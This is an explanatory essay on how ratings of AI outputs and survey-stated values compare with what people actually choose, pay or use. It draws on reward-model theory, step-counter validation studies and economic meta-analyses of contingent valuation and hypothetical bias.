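# Ratings of AI outputs compared with what people accept, edit, reuse and return to

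## What does it mean for a rating and a choice to agree?

A stated preference is what a person says they prefer or would pay, in a survey, a rating or a vote. A revealed preference is what a person's choices imply they prefer, given the options, prices and information they had. Economists have compared the two since the 1960s, mostly for things that aren't sold in markets, such as cleaner air or a day's fishing on a public reservoir. The comparison now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers train and rank language models partly on what people say about the outputs. Revealed use is the separate record of what people then do with those outputs, such as keeping a suggested line of code, rewriting a drafted email or coming back the next week. It may not match what they said.

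### Ratings, pairwise preferences and arena votes

A rating is a number given to one output or one conversation. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on tailoring language models to individual users, participants ranked four models and then scored each one on sliders from 0 to 100. They used one slider to score the model "according to your preferences", another to rate how engaging the conversation had been, and a third to rate how likely it was that the model knew their preferences. Each participant did this in four domains, giving 16 scores on each slider.

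In a pairwise preference, an annotator, someone whom a developer pays to judge AI outputs, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one instead of giving a number. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) notes that people often find this easier than placing a single answer on a calibrated scale. A developer can also have a judge pick the best of several answers, then pair it with a random loser or the worst of the batch. If the losing answer in every pair is obviously bad, the choices contain very little information about close calls.

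In an arena vote, a volunteer on a public website types their own prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site turns these pairwise preferences into a ranking. The volunteer asked the question, whereas an annotator usually judges answers to someone else's, but neither has to use the answer they picked.

Much of this data goes into a reward model, a model that predicts which output people would favour. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the standard sequence: annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then fine-tune the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model gives answer $A$ a score $r(A)$, and training adjusts the scores so that the formula

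$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

fits the annotators' choices as closely as possible (this is the Bradley–Terry model, which can also rank whole models from arena votes). An answer that scores one point above its rival should win about 73% of the time. It makes no difference whether the two scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101, because only the gap enters the formula. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, advises testing a reward model on pairs it has not seen and on its effects downstream, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

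### Why neither kind of preference can be taken at face value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a person's subjective ranking of X above Y. Because nobody can observe that ranking directly, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Under the simplest such rule, X is at least as good as Y for a person if that person ever chose X from a set that also contained Y.

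The rule can easily fail when manners or beliefs affect a choice. The encyclopedia gives the example of a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange. Applied literally, the rule implies that she is indifferent between an apple and no dessert, since she chose each when the other was available. In fact she wanted the apple both times and declined it only to be polite. Beliefs matter too, because a student's choice of university course depends on what she thinks it will lead to, whereas a choice between two sweets may reflect little more than taste. Likewise, a programmer who accepts a suggestion with a hidden bug may have revealed little more than a belief that the code works. The definition of revealed preference therefore has to mention the options and information a person had.

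Stated preferences avoid some of this, since a survey can hold the options fixed and describe them fully, but the respondent has nothing at stake in the answer. One can read an answer as a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind or, as the encyclopedia also allows, as another piece of behaviour. The second reading seems sensible for paid annotation, because annotators have reasons for moving a slider, such as finishing the task or seeming cooperative, that have little to do with the output. Ghafouri and colleagues review sixty years of evidence that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion. They also cite an old finding relevant to choosing between ratings and pairwise comparisons, which is that people sometimes pick A over B in a direct choice yet rate B higher on a scale. So one person's stated preferences can conflict with each other even before they are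 compared with behaviour.

### Reliability, convergent validity and criterion validity

Step counters make the vocabulary easier to follow. In *How Well iPhones Measure Steps in Free-Living Conditions*, Amagasa, Kamada and colleagues (2019) had 54 adults wear a pedometer on the waist for a week while carrying their own iPhones as usual. The phones recorded an average of 9,253 steps a day and the pedometers 10,530, a shortfall of 12%. The most likely reason is that people didn't always carry their phones. The shortfall was 929 steps among people who almost always carried them and 3,036 among those who seldom did, although only four people were in the last group. The pedometer isn't perfectly accurate either. In an earlier comparison, the same model counted about 700 fewer steps a day than a reference pedometer.

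Reliability is the consistency of one instrument. Two pedometers of the same make on the same belt should give about the same count. Convergent validity is the degree to which two different, imperfect measures of the same thing agree, such as the phone and the pedometer. Criterion validity is the degree to which a measure agrees with a standard that people accept as correct. For steps, that standard can be a count made by someone watching the walker. *Validity of Consumer Activity Monitors and an Algorithm Using Smartphone Data* used this standard to test 11 activity monitors and four smartphones with 18 adults.

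The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) made the classic case for testing a trait by more than one method in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They argued that any test score mixes the trait with the method of measuring it, and that a researcher with only one method cannot tell the two apart. They put reliability and validity on a single continuum. Agreement between two very similar methods is evidence of reliability, and the more the methods differ, the more their agreement counts as evidence of validity. Their full procedure uses several methods to measure each of several traits and tabulates the correlations, which needs more data than most comparisons of ratings with behaviour have.

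The same person may give the same AI output very different ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found one annotator who saw the same exchange three times, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. This is an extreme case from a set of 44 that they selected because the same annotator's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. Consistent scores can also mislead, for example when an annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" but the developer meant "useful to someone in distress".

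Whether a comparison tests convergent or criterion validity depends on how much we trust the second measure. Carson, Flores and colleagues (1995), in *Contingent Valuation and Revealed Preference Methodologies*, reserve "criterion" for a value known to be the truth. They treat comparisons of surveys with behaviour as convergent because estimates from behaviour also rest on assumptions, such as the value of an hour of a visitor's travel time. An actual payment comes closer to a criterion. Accepting a code suggestion or returning to a chatbot does not, without further evidence about why the person did it, so comparisons of ratings with use are nearly always convergent tests.

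### Agreement in level and agreement in order

Suppose a survey puts the value of a park visit at $10 and people's behaviour implies $9. The two measures nearly agree in level. If both also put the park above the swimming pool, they agree in order. One kind of agreement does not guarantee the other. A survey that doubled every value would keep the order but get the levels badly wrong, and two measures with the same average could rank every item differently.

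Carson and colleagues report both kinds of agreement for 616 comparisons from 83 studies. On average, the survey values were 0.89 times the values from behaviour, which is agreement in level. The rank correlation was 0.78, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The figures for phones and pedometers happen to be almost the same, with a ratio of 0.88 and a rank correlation of 0.78. Yet when Amagasa and colleagues sorted their participants into quarters by step count, only 54% were in the same quarter on both devices.

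A government deciding whether to clean up a lake needs to know how large the benefit is, because it has to weigh that benefit against a cost in money. A reward model mostly needs to put answers in the right order, which is enough to pick the better of two. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes correct ranking the goal of training, so changing the scores does no harm if the ranking stays the same. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) goes further, raising the possibility that if the reward can be observed only through pairwise comparisons, there may be no true number behind them, only an ordering.

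The spacing between a reward model's scores can matter as well as their order, because reinforcement learning, the usual method of fine-tuning against a reward model, maximises the average score. Suppose one version of a language model gives answers that always score 5, and another gives answers that score 9 half the time and 0 the other half. The first version has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. Squaring every score keeps the ranking of individual answers the same, but the second version then has the higher average, 40.5 against 25. The absolute level of the scores does not matter, because adding a constant to every score, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the best policy unchanged. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) uses this result to justify training on order instead of absolute values.

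Agreement about order also depends on what is being ranked. A reward model learns to rank answers to the same prompt, so a score of 3 for a poem and 2 for tax advice doesn't mean that the user who asked for the poem was better served. A leaderboard ranks whole models across many prompts, and the ranking can change with the mix of prompts. Someone deciding whether the top model is worth twice the price needs a measure of how good the models are, which a ranking doesn't provide.

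Errors in level don't change the order if they affect everything equally. In the step data, the phones missed more of the women's steps than the men's. By pedometer, the women walked 1,285 more steps a day than the men, though with so few people the gap could be chance. By phone, the gap was 102. Most of the women kept their phones in bags, where the phones missed more steps, while nearly all the men kept theirs in pockets. Similarly, a preference for long answers among raters wouldn't change the order of models if they all wrote at the same length, but it would raise the ratings of any model that wrote more.

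### Shared biases and unexplained disagreement

Two measures can agree because both are wrong in the same way. Wrist-worn trackers, for example, tend to mistake arm movements for steps, so two of them on a person washing dishes might agree closely and both be wrong. In the test against observed steps, the average error across all the devices ranged from 48% to 861% during everyday activities that involved the arms.

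Human judges can also give related scores to different qualities. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1920 study in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices correlated at 0.63, probably because of how the raters judged rather than because the two traits were so closely related. The same may be true of the slider scores in *PRISM-X*. Scores for preference and engagingness were the most strongly related of the three pairs, perhaps because people like engaging conversations or because the same person was moving similar sliders in the same sitting.

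Agreement between two measures is stronger evidence when they have little in common. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) gave language models economists' valuation surveys. The main patterns held up under different statistical estimators, but the estimators all used the same answers, so the paper calls this a weak test. Agreement was worse when the researchers changed the form of the question. Ratings and behaviour look far more independent than two estimators, but they can still share a bias. A confident tone could earn an answer a high rating and also persuade a user to accept it when it is wrong.

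Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities when two methods fail to converge: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. In one of their examples, a 1934 study measured schoolchildren's courtesy through classmates' ratings and a word-association test, and the two correlated at 0.13. The word test looks like the problem, since its reliability was only 0.28, compared with 0.82 for the ratings. But the classmates' ratings of courtesy also correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, so the ratings may have reflected little more than whom the children liked.

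The same explanations are possible when raters prefer one draft and users send another. The raters may have skimmed, the users may have been in a hurry, or "better" may mean something different to a reader than to someone who has to sign the email. The two results alone aren't enough to tell which is true. With the step counters, the clue came from a questionnaire in which the researchers asked people how often they carried their phones.

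## How closely do survey values match values inferred from behaviour?

Carson and colleagues trace the comparison of surveys with behaviour back to 1966, when Jack Knetsch and Robert Davis used both to value outdoor recreation in the forests of northern Maine. Such places have no market price, so researchers who run surveys have to ask about a hypothetical payment, and those who study behaviour have to use what people spent on something else, such as petrol.

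### Contingent valuation

Contingent valuation is a survey method in which researchers describe a good and ask people what they would pay for it. The description covers what would change (say, a lake becoming clean enough to swim in) and how people would pay, for example through a tax or an entry fee. Respondents can name a figure themselves, but in a common format each person sees one price and answers yes or no. The researchers vary the price between respondents to see how quickly the share of yes answers falls as the price rises.

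Suppose they stop visitors at a lake and ask whether they would still have come if the trip had cost some amount *a* more. They might fit this curve to the answers:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b - ca)}}$$

Here *b* sets how many people would say yes at no extra cost, and *c* sets how quickly the yes answers fall away. If *b* is 2 and *c* is 0.1, then 73% of visitors say yes to an extra $10, half say yes to $20 and 27% say yes to $30. The average willingness to pay is the area under the curve from a price of zero upwards:

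$$\text{average} = \frac{\ln(1 + e^{b})}{c}$$

For this lake the average is about $21 a visit.

### Travel cost, hedonic pricing and averting behaviour

Visiting a lake costs money even when entry is free. People who live further away pay more per trip and usually come less often, so economists using the travel-cost method treat the cost of the trip as an entry fee that varies from town to town. In this made-up example, 100 people live in each of three towns.

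| Town | Cost of a trip | Visits per person per year | Consumer surplus per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | $10 | 4 | $80 |
| Middle | $20 | 3 | $45 |
| Far | $30 | 2 | $20 |

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that people would pay and what they actually pay. In the table, people make one fewer visit for each extra $10, so visits would stop at $50 if that pattern continued. If people in the three towns have the same tastes, someone from the near town would respond to higher costs in the same way. Their surplus is the area under their demand line between $10 and $50, which is half of 4 visits times $40, or $80 a year. Adding up all 300 people gives $14,500 of surplus from 900 visits, or about $16 a visit.

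On these figures, the survey value is 1.3 times the value from behaviour, but the trip costs in the table only include fuel. Suppose every $10 of fuel also means an hour of driving, and the analyst values that hour at $10, a third of a $30 hourly wage. This doubles both the cost of every trip and the surplus, so the lake is worth $32 a visit. The ratio of survey to behaviour then drops from 1.3 to 0.66, even though the survey answers and the trips are the same.

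The assumption about tastes can also fail. Keen anglers may have moved to the near town because of the lake, and their frequent visits would then reflect their keenness as well as the low cost of getting there.

Real data rarely fall on a straight line. Rolfe and Dyack, in *Testing for convergent validity between travel cost and contingent valuation estimates*, use a model for counts of trips in which each extra dollar of cost reduces the expected number of trips by a constant percentage:

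$$\ln \lambda = \beta_0 + \beta_{TC} \times TC, \qquad \text{surplus per trip} = -\frac{1}{\beta_{TC}}$$

In this formula, λ is the expected number of trips and *TC* is the travel cost. The surplus is the area under the demand curve above the current cost, which is −λ/β, so the surplus per trip is −1/β. If an extra dollar cuts trips by about 2%, β is about −0.02 and the surplus is about $50 a trip.

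Economists use hedonic pricing to estimate the value of a good from the price of something else, usually a house or a job. For example, they compare the prices of houses with different levels of aircraft noise, control for size and age, and take the extra that buyers pay for a quieter house as the value of quiet. With jobs, they measure the extra pay for danger. If workers accept an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of death for $500 a year, 10,000 of them together receive $5 million for one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

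Averting behaviour is what people do to protect themselves from a harm, such as buying a water filter. Economists use its cost to estimate what avoiding the harm is worth. The estimate will be too high if people also bought the filter for the taste. The method also assumes that people know about the harm but, as Carson and colleagues point out, lake users may be unaware of an invisible toxin that the researcher knows about.

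### The 616 comparisons

Carson and colleagues searched a bibliography of more than 1,600 papers on contingent valuation for studies that had used both approaches. They also searched for theses, conference papers and government reports, because they suspected that journals would favour comparisons in which the two values either matched almost exactly or differed wildly. A study qualified if it used both approaches to value essentially the same quasi-public good, something that governments provide and many people share, such as a park or clean air. They excluded private goods and surveys that asked how much compensation people would accept for a loss.

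The 83 qualifying studies date from 1966 to 1994. Of their 616 comparisons, 432 concern recreation (mostly outdoor), 163 concern environmental amenities such as air and water quality, and only 21 concern health risks. The values inferred from behaviour came from travel cost in 478 comparisons, hedonic pricing in 62, averting behaviour in 28, and real or simulated markets for the good in 48.

Some studies supplied far more comparisons than others, and one on hunting bighorn sheep in Alberta supplied 72. Carson and colleagues therefore summarised the ratio of survey value to behavioural value in three ways.

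| Data | Mean ratio | 95% interval | Median ratio | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 616 comparisons | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Without the highest and lowest 5% | 0.77 | 0.74 to 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| One average for each of the 83 studies | 0.92 | 0.81 to 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The interval for all 616 comparisons is probably too narrow because it treats 72 figures about the same sheep hunters as independent, and the interval in the bottom row is probably too wide because it counts them as one. Either way, the survey values tended to be somewhat lower than the values from behaviour, and almost 70% of the ratios were below 1. Some economists had proposed dividing survey values by two or more to correct for exaggeration. Carson and colleagues thought this was unwarranted for such goods, because the survey value was more than double the behavioural one in only about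 5% of comparisons.

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, later described the 0.89 figure as a strong correlation between hypothetical and market behaviour, but it is the average ratio of levels. The mistake is easy to make because the ratio and the rank correlation are both a little below 1 and both seem favourable to surveys.

### How much the average hides

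The ratio of survey value to value from behaviour averaged 0.89, but individual ratios ranged from 0.005 to 10.3. The middle half lay between 0.38 and 1.12, and in a tenth of the comparisons the survey value was less than a tenth of the value from behaviour. A typical survey value therefore differed from the value from behaviour by much more than the 11% implied by the average.

The mean also depends on which value is divided by which. For example, ratios of 0.01 and 1.99 average exactly 1, which looks like perfect agreement, but the inverted ratios, 100 and about 0.5, average about 50. In the real data, when Carson and colleagues divided the behavioural value by the survey value, the mean was 5.67, which suggests that behaviour gives values more than five times as high. The median doesn't have this problem, because inverting the ratios also inverts the median, in this case from 0.75 to 1.34.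 The median is therefore safer to quote, and it shows that in the middle comparison the survey value was about a quarter lower than the behavioural one.

Much of the scatter comes from analysts' choices. A study of water quality in the Monongahela River in Pennsylvania supplied four of the ten highest ratios and seven of the ten lowest. Its assumptions were chosen to show how much an analyst's judgement matters, so these extremes overstate the variation in ordinary practice. But a study of fishing in the Swan River basin had no such purpose, and its survey values were still about five times one behavioural estimate and half the other.

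Travel time explains part of the scatter in ordinary studies. With the extremes removed, survey values averaged 0.80 times the figures from travel-cost models of a single site and 0.70 times those from models of several sites. Carson and colleagues say the single-site ratio is higher largely because many single-site models put no value on travel time, like the fuel-only version of the made-up lake. The ratio of survey values to hedonic pricing values was 0.62. Hedonic pricing requires the analyst to choose a mathematical form for the price equation, and different forms can give very different values from the same data.

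A few large values can dominate the ordinary correlation. The largest in the data is the value of having a house outside an earthquake zone in Los Angeles, which was $5,920 from behaviour and $4,650 from the survey. Almost any method would put that above the value of a day's fishing. When Carson and colleagues excluded every comparison with a value above $500 from the full data, the ordinary correlation fell to 0.60. The rank correlation fell only to 0.72, so the agreement about order doesn't depend on a handful of expensive goods.

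The behavioural figures are themselves open to doubt. When a study gave several estimates, Carson and colleagues used all the available comparisons, since picking one would have brought in their own judgement. Removing whole categories made little difference. Without hedonic pricing, the mean ratio in the trimmed data rose from 0.775 to 0.795, and without the real and simulated markets it fell to 0.752. Including unpublished studies mattered more. In the full data, the mean ratio was 1.01 for published studies and 0.83 for unpublished ones, so the published studies alone would have overstated the agreement.

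Including every estimate reduces the effect of one analyst's odd choices, but not of a convention that many analysts share. If a third of the wage is the wrong value for an hour in the car, every study that uses it will be wrong in the same direction. There is therefore good evidence that surveys and behaviour rank these goods in much the same order, and in about three-quarters of the comparisons the two values were within a factor of three of each other. There is much weaker evidence on whether the survey values were really too low.

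Researchers can also check whether people respond to prices as their survey answers imply. A survey in Perth, Australia, implied that a 10% rise in the price of water would cut household use by 2%. Economists who studied demand after the rates had changed estimated a cut of 1% to 4.3%. Surveys matched behaviour much less closely in the boom towns of the American West, where researchers studied how readily people would trade wages for better municipal infrastructure. Wage data gave an elasticity of −0.35, compared with about −0.04 from the surveys.

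Behaviour is sometimes less consistent than survey answers. Economists tested bighorn sheep hunters' survey answers and actual trips against the basic rules of consistent choice. Most of the data from both sources passed, but the survey answers broke the rules less often than the trips did. One possible reason is that the options in a survey are fixed, while a real hunter has to work around the weather and other people's plans.

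### Later comparisons, and goods that nobody visits

Later results are mostly similar. In early 2006, Rolfe and Dyack surveyed 790 visitors to the Coorong, a stretch of lakes and lagoons at the mouth of Australia's Murray River. The travel cost method gave $149 per adult per day, and contingent valuation gave $116, or 0.78 times as much. Both figures came from the same questionnaire, so the behavioural data were partly visitors' memories of their own trips.

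The direction of the gap is surprising, because tests with real payments usually find that people overstate what they would pay. Rolfe and Dyack found no single cause that explained the gap. Changing the value of travel time, or leaving it out, made no significant difference, although that choice matters a lot for the made-up lake. They suspect a combination of causes. Visitors had decided to travel before the trip but answered the survey during it, when they may have had other destinations in mind. Some may have said no because they were unsure, or for strategic reasons, such as a fear that a high figure would lead to an entry fee.

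Rolfe and Dyack also describe later meta-analyses. The largest, by Shrestha and Loomis, covered 682 values from 131 studies of outdoor recreation in the United States and again found lower values from surveys. An analysis of coral reefs found the same for recreation. For wetlands, one analysis found lower values from contingent valuation and another found higher ones. Some of these analyses compare values from different studies instead of pairing two values for the same place, so differences between places can get mixed up with differences between methods.

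Charles (2021) nevertheless reports that stated and revealed values have rarely been confirmed to converge. This is compatible with an average ratio near 1, because two methods can give similar values on average across 83 studies and still differ in most of them.

All of this evidence concerns goods that leave some trace in behaviour, mostly places people visit. The fiercest argument about contingent valuation has been over goods that few people use directly. Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012), in *From Exxon to BP*, trace it to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, which fouled 1,300 miles of shoreline in Alaska. Someone in Ohio might care a great deal about that coast without ever going there. Economists can ask them what protecting it is worth, but there is no trip or house price to compare the answer with. Good agreement between surveys and behaviour on fishing trips is some reason to take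 the answer seriously, but fishing is a familiar activity with familiar costs, and people may find it much easier to value than a coast they have never seen.

### A sound method and a sound study

Economists who assess these techniques separate the validity of a method from the validity of a single study that uses it. A method, such as contingent valuation, is a broad set of procedures whose record builds up over many studies by different teams. A single study's validity also depends on how the researchers carried it out. They may have described the lake badly, interviewed only weekend visitors or chosen a form of payment that people resented.

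Three kinds of evidence bear on the validity of both survey values and values inferred from behaviour. Content validity concerns whether the questions, sample and analysis suit the value that the researchers want to measure. Construct validity concerns whether the results behave as they should. For instance, fewer people should say yes at higher prices, and the figure should be close to one from another method. This agreement between methods is called convergent validity. Criterion validity requires a standard that people accept as correct. A study can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a badly worded survey and a travel-cost model that ignores time both produce a value of $16, the match may be a coincidence.

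The 616 comparisons are mainly evidence about contingent valuation as a method. They are a reason to take it seriously for recreation, but they don't show that a particular survey is accurate, since 10% of the survey values in the same data were less than a tenth of the corresponding values inferred from behaviour. One bad mismatch isn't enough to reject the method either, because the error may be in that survey or in the behavioural figure.

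Which kind of validity matters more depends on how someone uses the estimate. Oregon State University's *Recreation Use Values Database* (2025) holds 4,023 estimates from 527 documents on recreation in the United States and Canada. A U.S. Forest Service report based on an earlier edition provides average values that land managers can combine with visitor numbers. Managers who use an average can tolerate a few poor studies because their errors partly cancel, but a bias that runs through the whole method remains in the average. A court valuing damage to a particular lake has more reason to worry about errors in an individual study, because it may have only one.

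The same distinction applies to ratings of AI outputs. If raters and users usually agreed about code, that would be a reason to trust ratings of code in general, but not to trust a particular dataset whose annotators had misread their instructions.

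## What happens when people have to pay what they said they would?

A real payment is a stricter test of a survey than a travel-cost estimate, because it needs far fewer assumptions. Researchers can offer the same good to two randomly chosen groups, ask one group what they would pay, and have the other group actually pay. If the first group's figure is higher, the most likely reason is that they didn't have to pay it. Economists call this difference hypothetical bias and usually express it as the hypothetical value divided by the actual one, so a ratio of 2 means that people said they would pay twice what they did pay.

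Travel costs also differ from a price in ways that an analyst can't easily correct. *Measuring Values of Extramarket Goods* (Bishop and Heberlein, 1979) points out that visitors may not notice some of the costs, such as wear on their tyres, and don't pay them at the moment they decide to fish or hunt. An admission fee is due at once, usually in cash. People also combine a visit with work or other stops, so the analyst has to decide how much of the petrol to count towards the lake.

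Payments aren't a perfect measure of value either. Someone who values a nature reserve at $50 may give nothing to an appeal and hope other people's donations will pay for it. Murphy and colleagues assume that cash payments measure true value, which seems safe for a pint of strawberries but less so for a donation.

### The goose permits

In October 1978, nearly 14,000 hunters held permits for the early goose season in the Horicon Zone of Wisconsin. Each permit allowed its holder to take at most one goose in a fortnight. Bishop and Heberlein drew three random samples of these hunters. They posted cheques for between $1 and $200 to 237 of them and told them to return either the cheque or the permit. Another 353 received a questionnaire about hypothetical offers, and 300 received one designed for a travel-cost estimate.

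A hunter who sent back a $50 cheque valued his permit at more than $50, and one who kept the cheque valued it at less. Because the amounts varied, Bishop and Heberlein could measure how the share of sellers rose with the offer and work out an average value, much as researchers do with yes-or-no survey questions.

| Method | Value per permit | Ratio to cash offers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash offers for the permit | $63 | 1.00 |
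| Survey: willingness to sell | $101 | 1.60 |
| Survey: willingness to pay | $21 | 0.33 |
| Travel cost, time worth nothing | $11 | 0.17 |
| Travel cost, time worth a quarter of the median income rate | $28 | 0.44 |
| Travel cost, time worth half of the median income rate | $45 | 0.71 |

Bishop and Heberlein concluded that the surveys were biased in both directions, with the hypothetical buying price too low and the hypothetical selling price too high. Only the selling prices can be compared like for like. The cheques measured what hunters would accept for a permit they already had, and people commonly ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Nobody bought a permit with real money, so there is no actual buying price to compare with the hypothetical $21.

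Later reviewers have therefore cited the experiment for opposite conclusions. Murphy and colleagues list it among the studies in which hypothetical values exceeded actual ones. Zawojska and Czajkowski (2015), in *Re-examining empirical evidence on contingent valuation*, list it among those in which people reported less than their behaviour implied. The first reading seems better because it compares hypothetical selling prices with actual selling prices.

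The travel-cost figures also estimate what hunters would pay rather than what they would accept, so some of their shortfall may have nothing to do with travel. As with the made-up lake, the result depends heavily on the value the analyst puts on time, which moves the permit estimate from $11 to $45.

Bishop and Heberlein also warned their fellow economists about much older evidence that people don't always do what they say. In the early 1930s, La Piere wrote to 251 restaurants, hotels and similar businesses to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 91% said no and only one said yes. Yet a Chinese guest had already visited all 251, and only one had refused service. Refusing in a letter is easier than turning away a person at the door. Here, too, people's answers were a poor guide to their behaviour, although no price was involved and the businesses behaved better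 than they said they would.

### The typical gap and the average gap

By the early 2000s there were enough payment experiments to compare. Murphy and colleagues found 59 studies that reported both hypothetical and actual values. They kept the 28 that measured willingness to pay in money and used the same question format with and without real payment. Those 28 studies provided 83 comparisons.

The median ratio was 1.35, so in the middle comparison people overstated what they would pay by about a third. The mean was 2.60. Half of the ratios fell between 0.85 and 1.50, and 70% were below 2, but the highest was 25.08. The ten highest averaged 10.3 and the other 73 averaged 1.54, so those ten account for almost half of the sum of all the ratios.

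Which figure to use depends on the purpose. The median is a better guide to how far off an ordinary survey is likely to be. If an agency divided every survey value by 2.6 to be safe, a survey with the median exaggeration would end up at about half the actual value. But an agency that adds up the benefits of many projects can't ignore the extreme cases, because the lowest ratio in the data was 0.76 and there are no equally large understatements to cancel them. Murphy and colleagues found no pattern in the very high ratios and thought it premature to dismiss them as outliers.

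The skew also didn't come from a few studies that reported many results. When Murphy and colleagues averaged similar results within each study, leaving 45 observations, the median rose to 1.50 and the mean to 3.26.

They also tried to predict what people paid from what people said, with this equation:

$$\ln(\text{actual}) = 0.199 + 0.498\,\ln(\text{hypothetical}) + 0.046\,[\ln(\text{hypothetical})]^2$$

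The equation accounts for 83% of the variation in actual values (on a logarithmic scale), which is evidence that hypothetical answers put goods in roughly the right order even when the amounts are wrong. But this is a fairly easy test of order, because the hypothetical values ranged from 8 cents to $301.

For a hypothetical value of $7.18, the median in the data, the equation predicts an actual payment of $3.89 and a ratio of 1.84. For $26.55, the mean, it predicts $10.24 and a ratio of 2.59. Murphy and colleagues concluded that the size of the hypothetical value was the main explanation for the bias, and that the bias may not be much of a problem for small amounts.

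That reassurance looks too strong. They say that a $10 answer has a predicted ratio of about 1, but their published equation gives about 2. The arithmetic may also produce part of the pattern. If the people in one experiment happen to give extravagant answers, that experiment will have both a high hypothetical value and a high ratio, whether or not expensive goods cause exaggeration.

### What makes the gap larger or smaller

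An earlier meta-analysis of 29 studies by List and Gallet (2001) found a larger gap, with people overstating what goods were worth to them by a factor of about three on average. They overstated less when buying than when selling, and less for private goods than for public ones.

Murphy and colleagues checked these results against the original papers and found 16 apparent coding errors. Correcting them changed the numbers but not the conclusions. The difference between buying and selling, however, depended on two ratios, 28.20 and 25.79, from a single study that had used an open-ended question for the hypothetical value and an auction for the real one. Without those two ratios, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The data also included the goose permits, with ratios from 0.30 to 1.60, and the low end appeared to be a hypothetical buying price divided by a cash selling price.

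The difference between private and public goods remained after these checks, but in Murphy and colleagues' own data it was significant in one model and not in another. Two other results were more consistent. The gap was smaller when people chose between options or said yes or no to a price than when they named a figure. It was larger among students, but all the student studies were laboratory experiments, so the laboratory setting could be the cause instead.

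Later meta-analyses have more data but still give different estimates of the gap. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which uses 462 observations from 87 studies, puts the overstatement at a factor of two. Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues (2019) found that hypothetical values were 3.2 times actual ones on average, but their pooled estimate was only 1.79 (95% interval 1.56 to 2.04). The pooled figure is probably lower because pooling gives less weight to imprecise comparisons. Results also varied so much between studies that the narrow interval is a poor guide to what the next study will find.

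Little, Broadbent and Berrens, in *Meta-Analysis of the Probability of Disparity between Actual and Hypothetical Valuation Responses*, checked only whether each study had reported a statistically significant gap between hypothetical and actual responses. This let them include experiments that recorded just the share of people who said yes to one price. About 60% of the 225 comparisons, from 96 studies, showed a gap. Some of the others may have come from experiments too small to detect one.

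A gap was about 31 percentage points less likely when people voted in a referendum on a public good than when they answered a yes-or-no question about a private good. List and Gallet's finding that public goods do worse may therefore have more to do with how researchers usually asked about them, since many questions were about voluntary contributions.

### When a truthful answer is in the respondent's interest

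The economists Carson and Groves (2007) proposed a reason why a referendum might do better. They argued that researchers had lumped together surveys that respondents had reason to answer truthfully and surveys that they didn't. Zawojska and Czajkowski set out the two main conditions for truthful answers. Respondents must care about the issue and believe that their answers may affect what happens, which is called consequentiality. The question format must also make telling the truth the respondent's best strategy, which is called incentive compatibility.

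Suppose a town asks residents whether it should build a park and charge every household a tax of *t* dollars. The park is worth *v* dollars to one resident, and her yes raises the probability that the town builds it by *p*. Then

$$\text{expected gain from saying yes} = p \times (v - t)$$

If the park is worth $12 to her and the tax is $20, saying yes has an expected loss of $8 times *p*, so she should say no. If the park is worth $30, she should say yes. This holds for any *p* above zero, however small. If *p* is zero, she neither gains nor loses by any answer, so the theory doesn't predict what she will say.

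The argument depends on the tax being compulsory. If the town asks for donations instead, the resident can say yes to encourage the project and then let her neighbours pay for it. People have a similar reason to exaggerate their interest in a new consumer product, because saying yes may lead the company to launch it and they can decide later whether to buy. If a product is already on sale, they may understate its worth to them, hoping to keep the price down.

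Other question formats can lead respondents to misstate their preferences. With three options, a respondent may pass over her favourite if she thinks it has no chance of winning, as voters sometimes do in presidential elections. In a series of yes-or-no questions, she may refuse an early offer because she expects a better one. When a survey asks for the most she would pay, she has no particular reason to answer truthfully.

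Several experiments have varied the chance that a vote will count, and their results support the theory. Zawojska and Czajkowski describe one by Carson, Groves and List in which participants voted in much the same way whether the chance was 20%, 50% or 80%. In another, by Landry and List, a 50% chance was enough to make survey values consistent with actual choices, while purely hypothetical votes gave different results.

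Two studies outside the laboratory compared surveys with real referendums. Johnston (2006) found no significant difference between a survey and a later public referendum. The survey had real consequences, because its results determined whether the referendum would take place. Vossler and Watson (2013) found that a survey predicted too few yes votes, but the difference disappeared among respondents who believed the survey mattered.

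Other results fit the formula less well. Cummings and Taylor (1998) gave votes a 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of being binding. At 25% and 50%, fewer people said yes than in the purely hypothetical vote, but the results still differed from those of the fully binding vote. The researchers could not detect a difference from the binding vote once the chance was above 50%, but under the formula 25% should have been enough to remove it. Vossler and Evans (2009) likewise found values close to those from a hypothetical survey when participants' votes had only a small influence on the outcome. The formula leaves out two effects that could each explain these results. People may treat a small chance as if it were none, or a larger stake may make them think harder.

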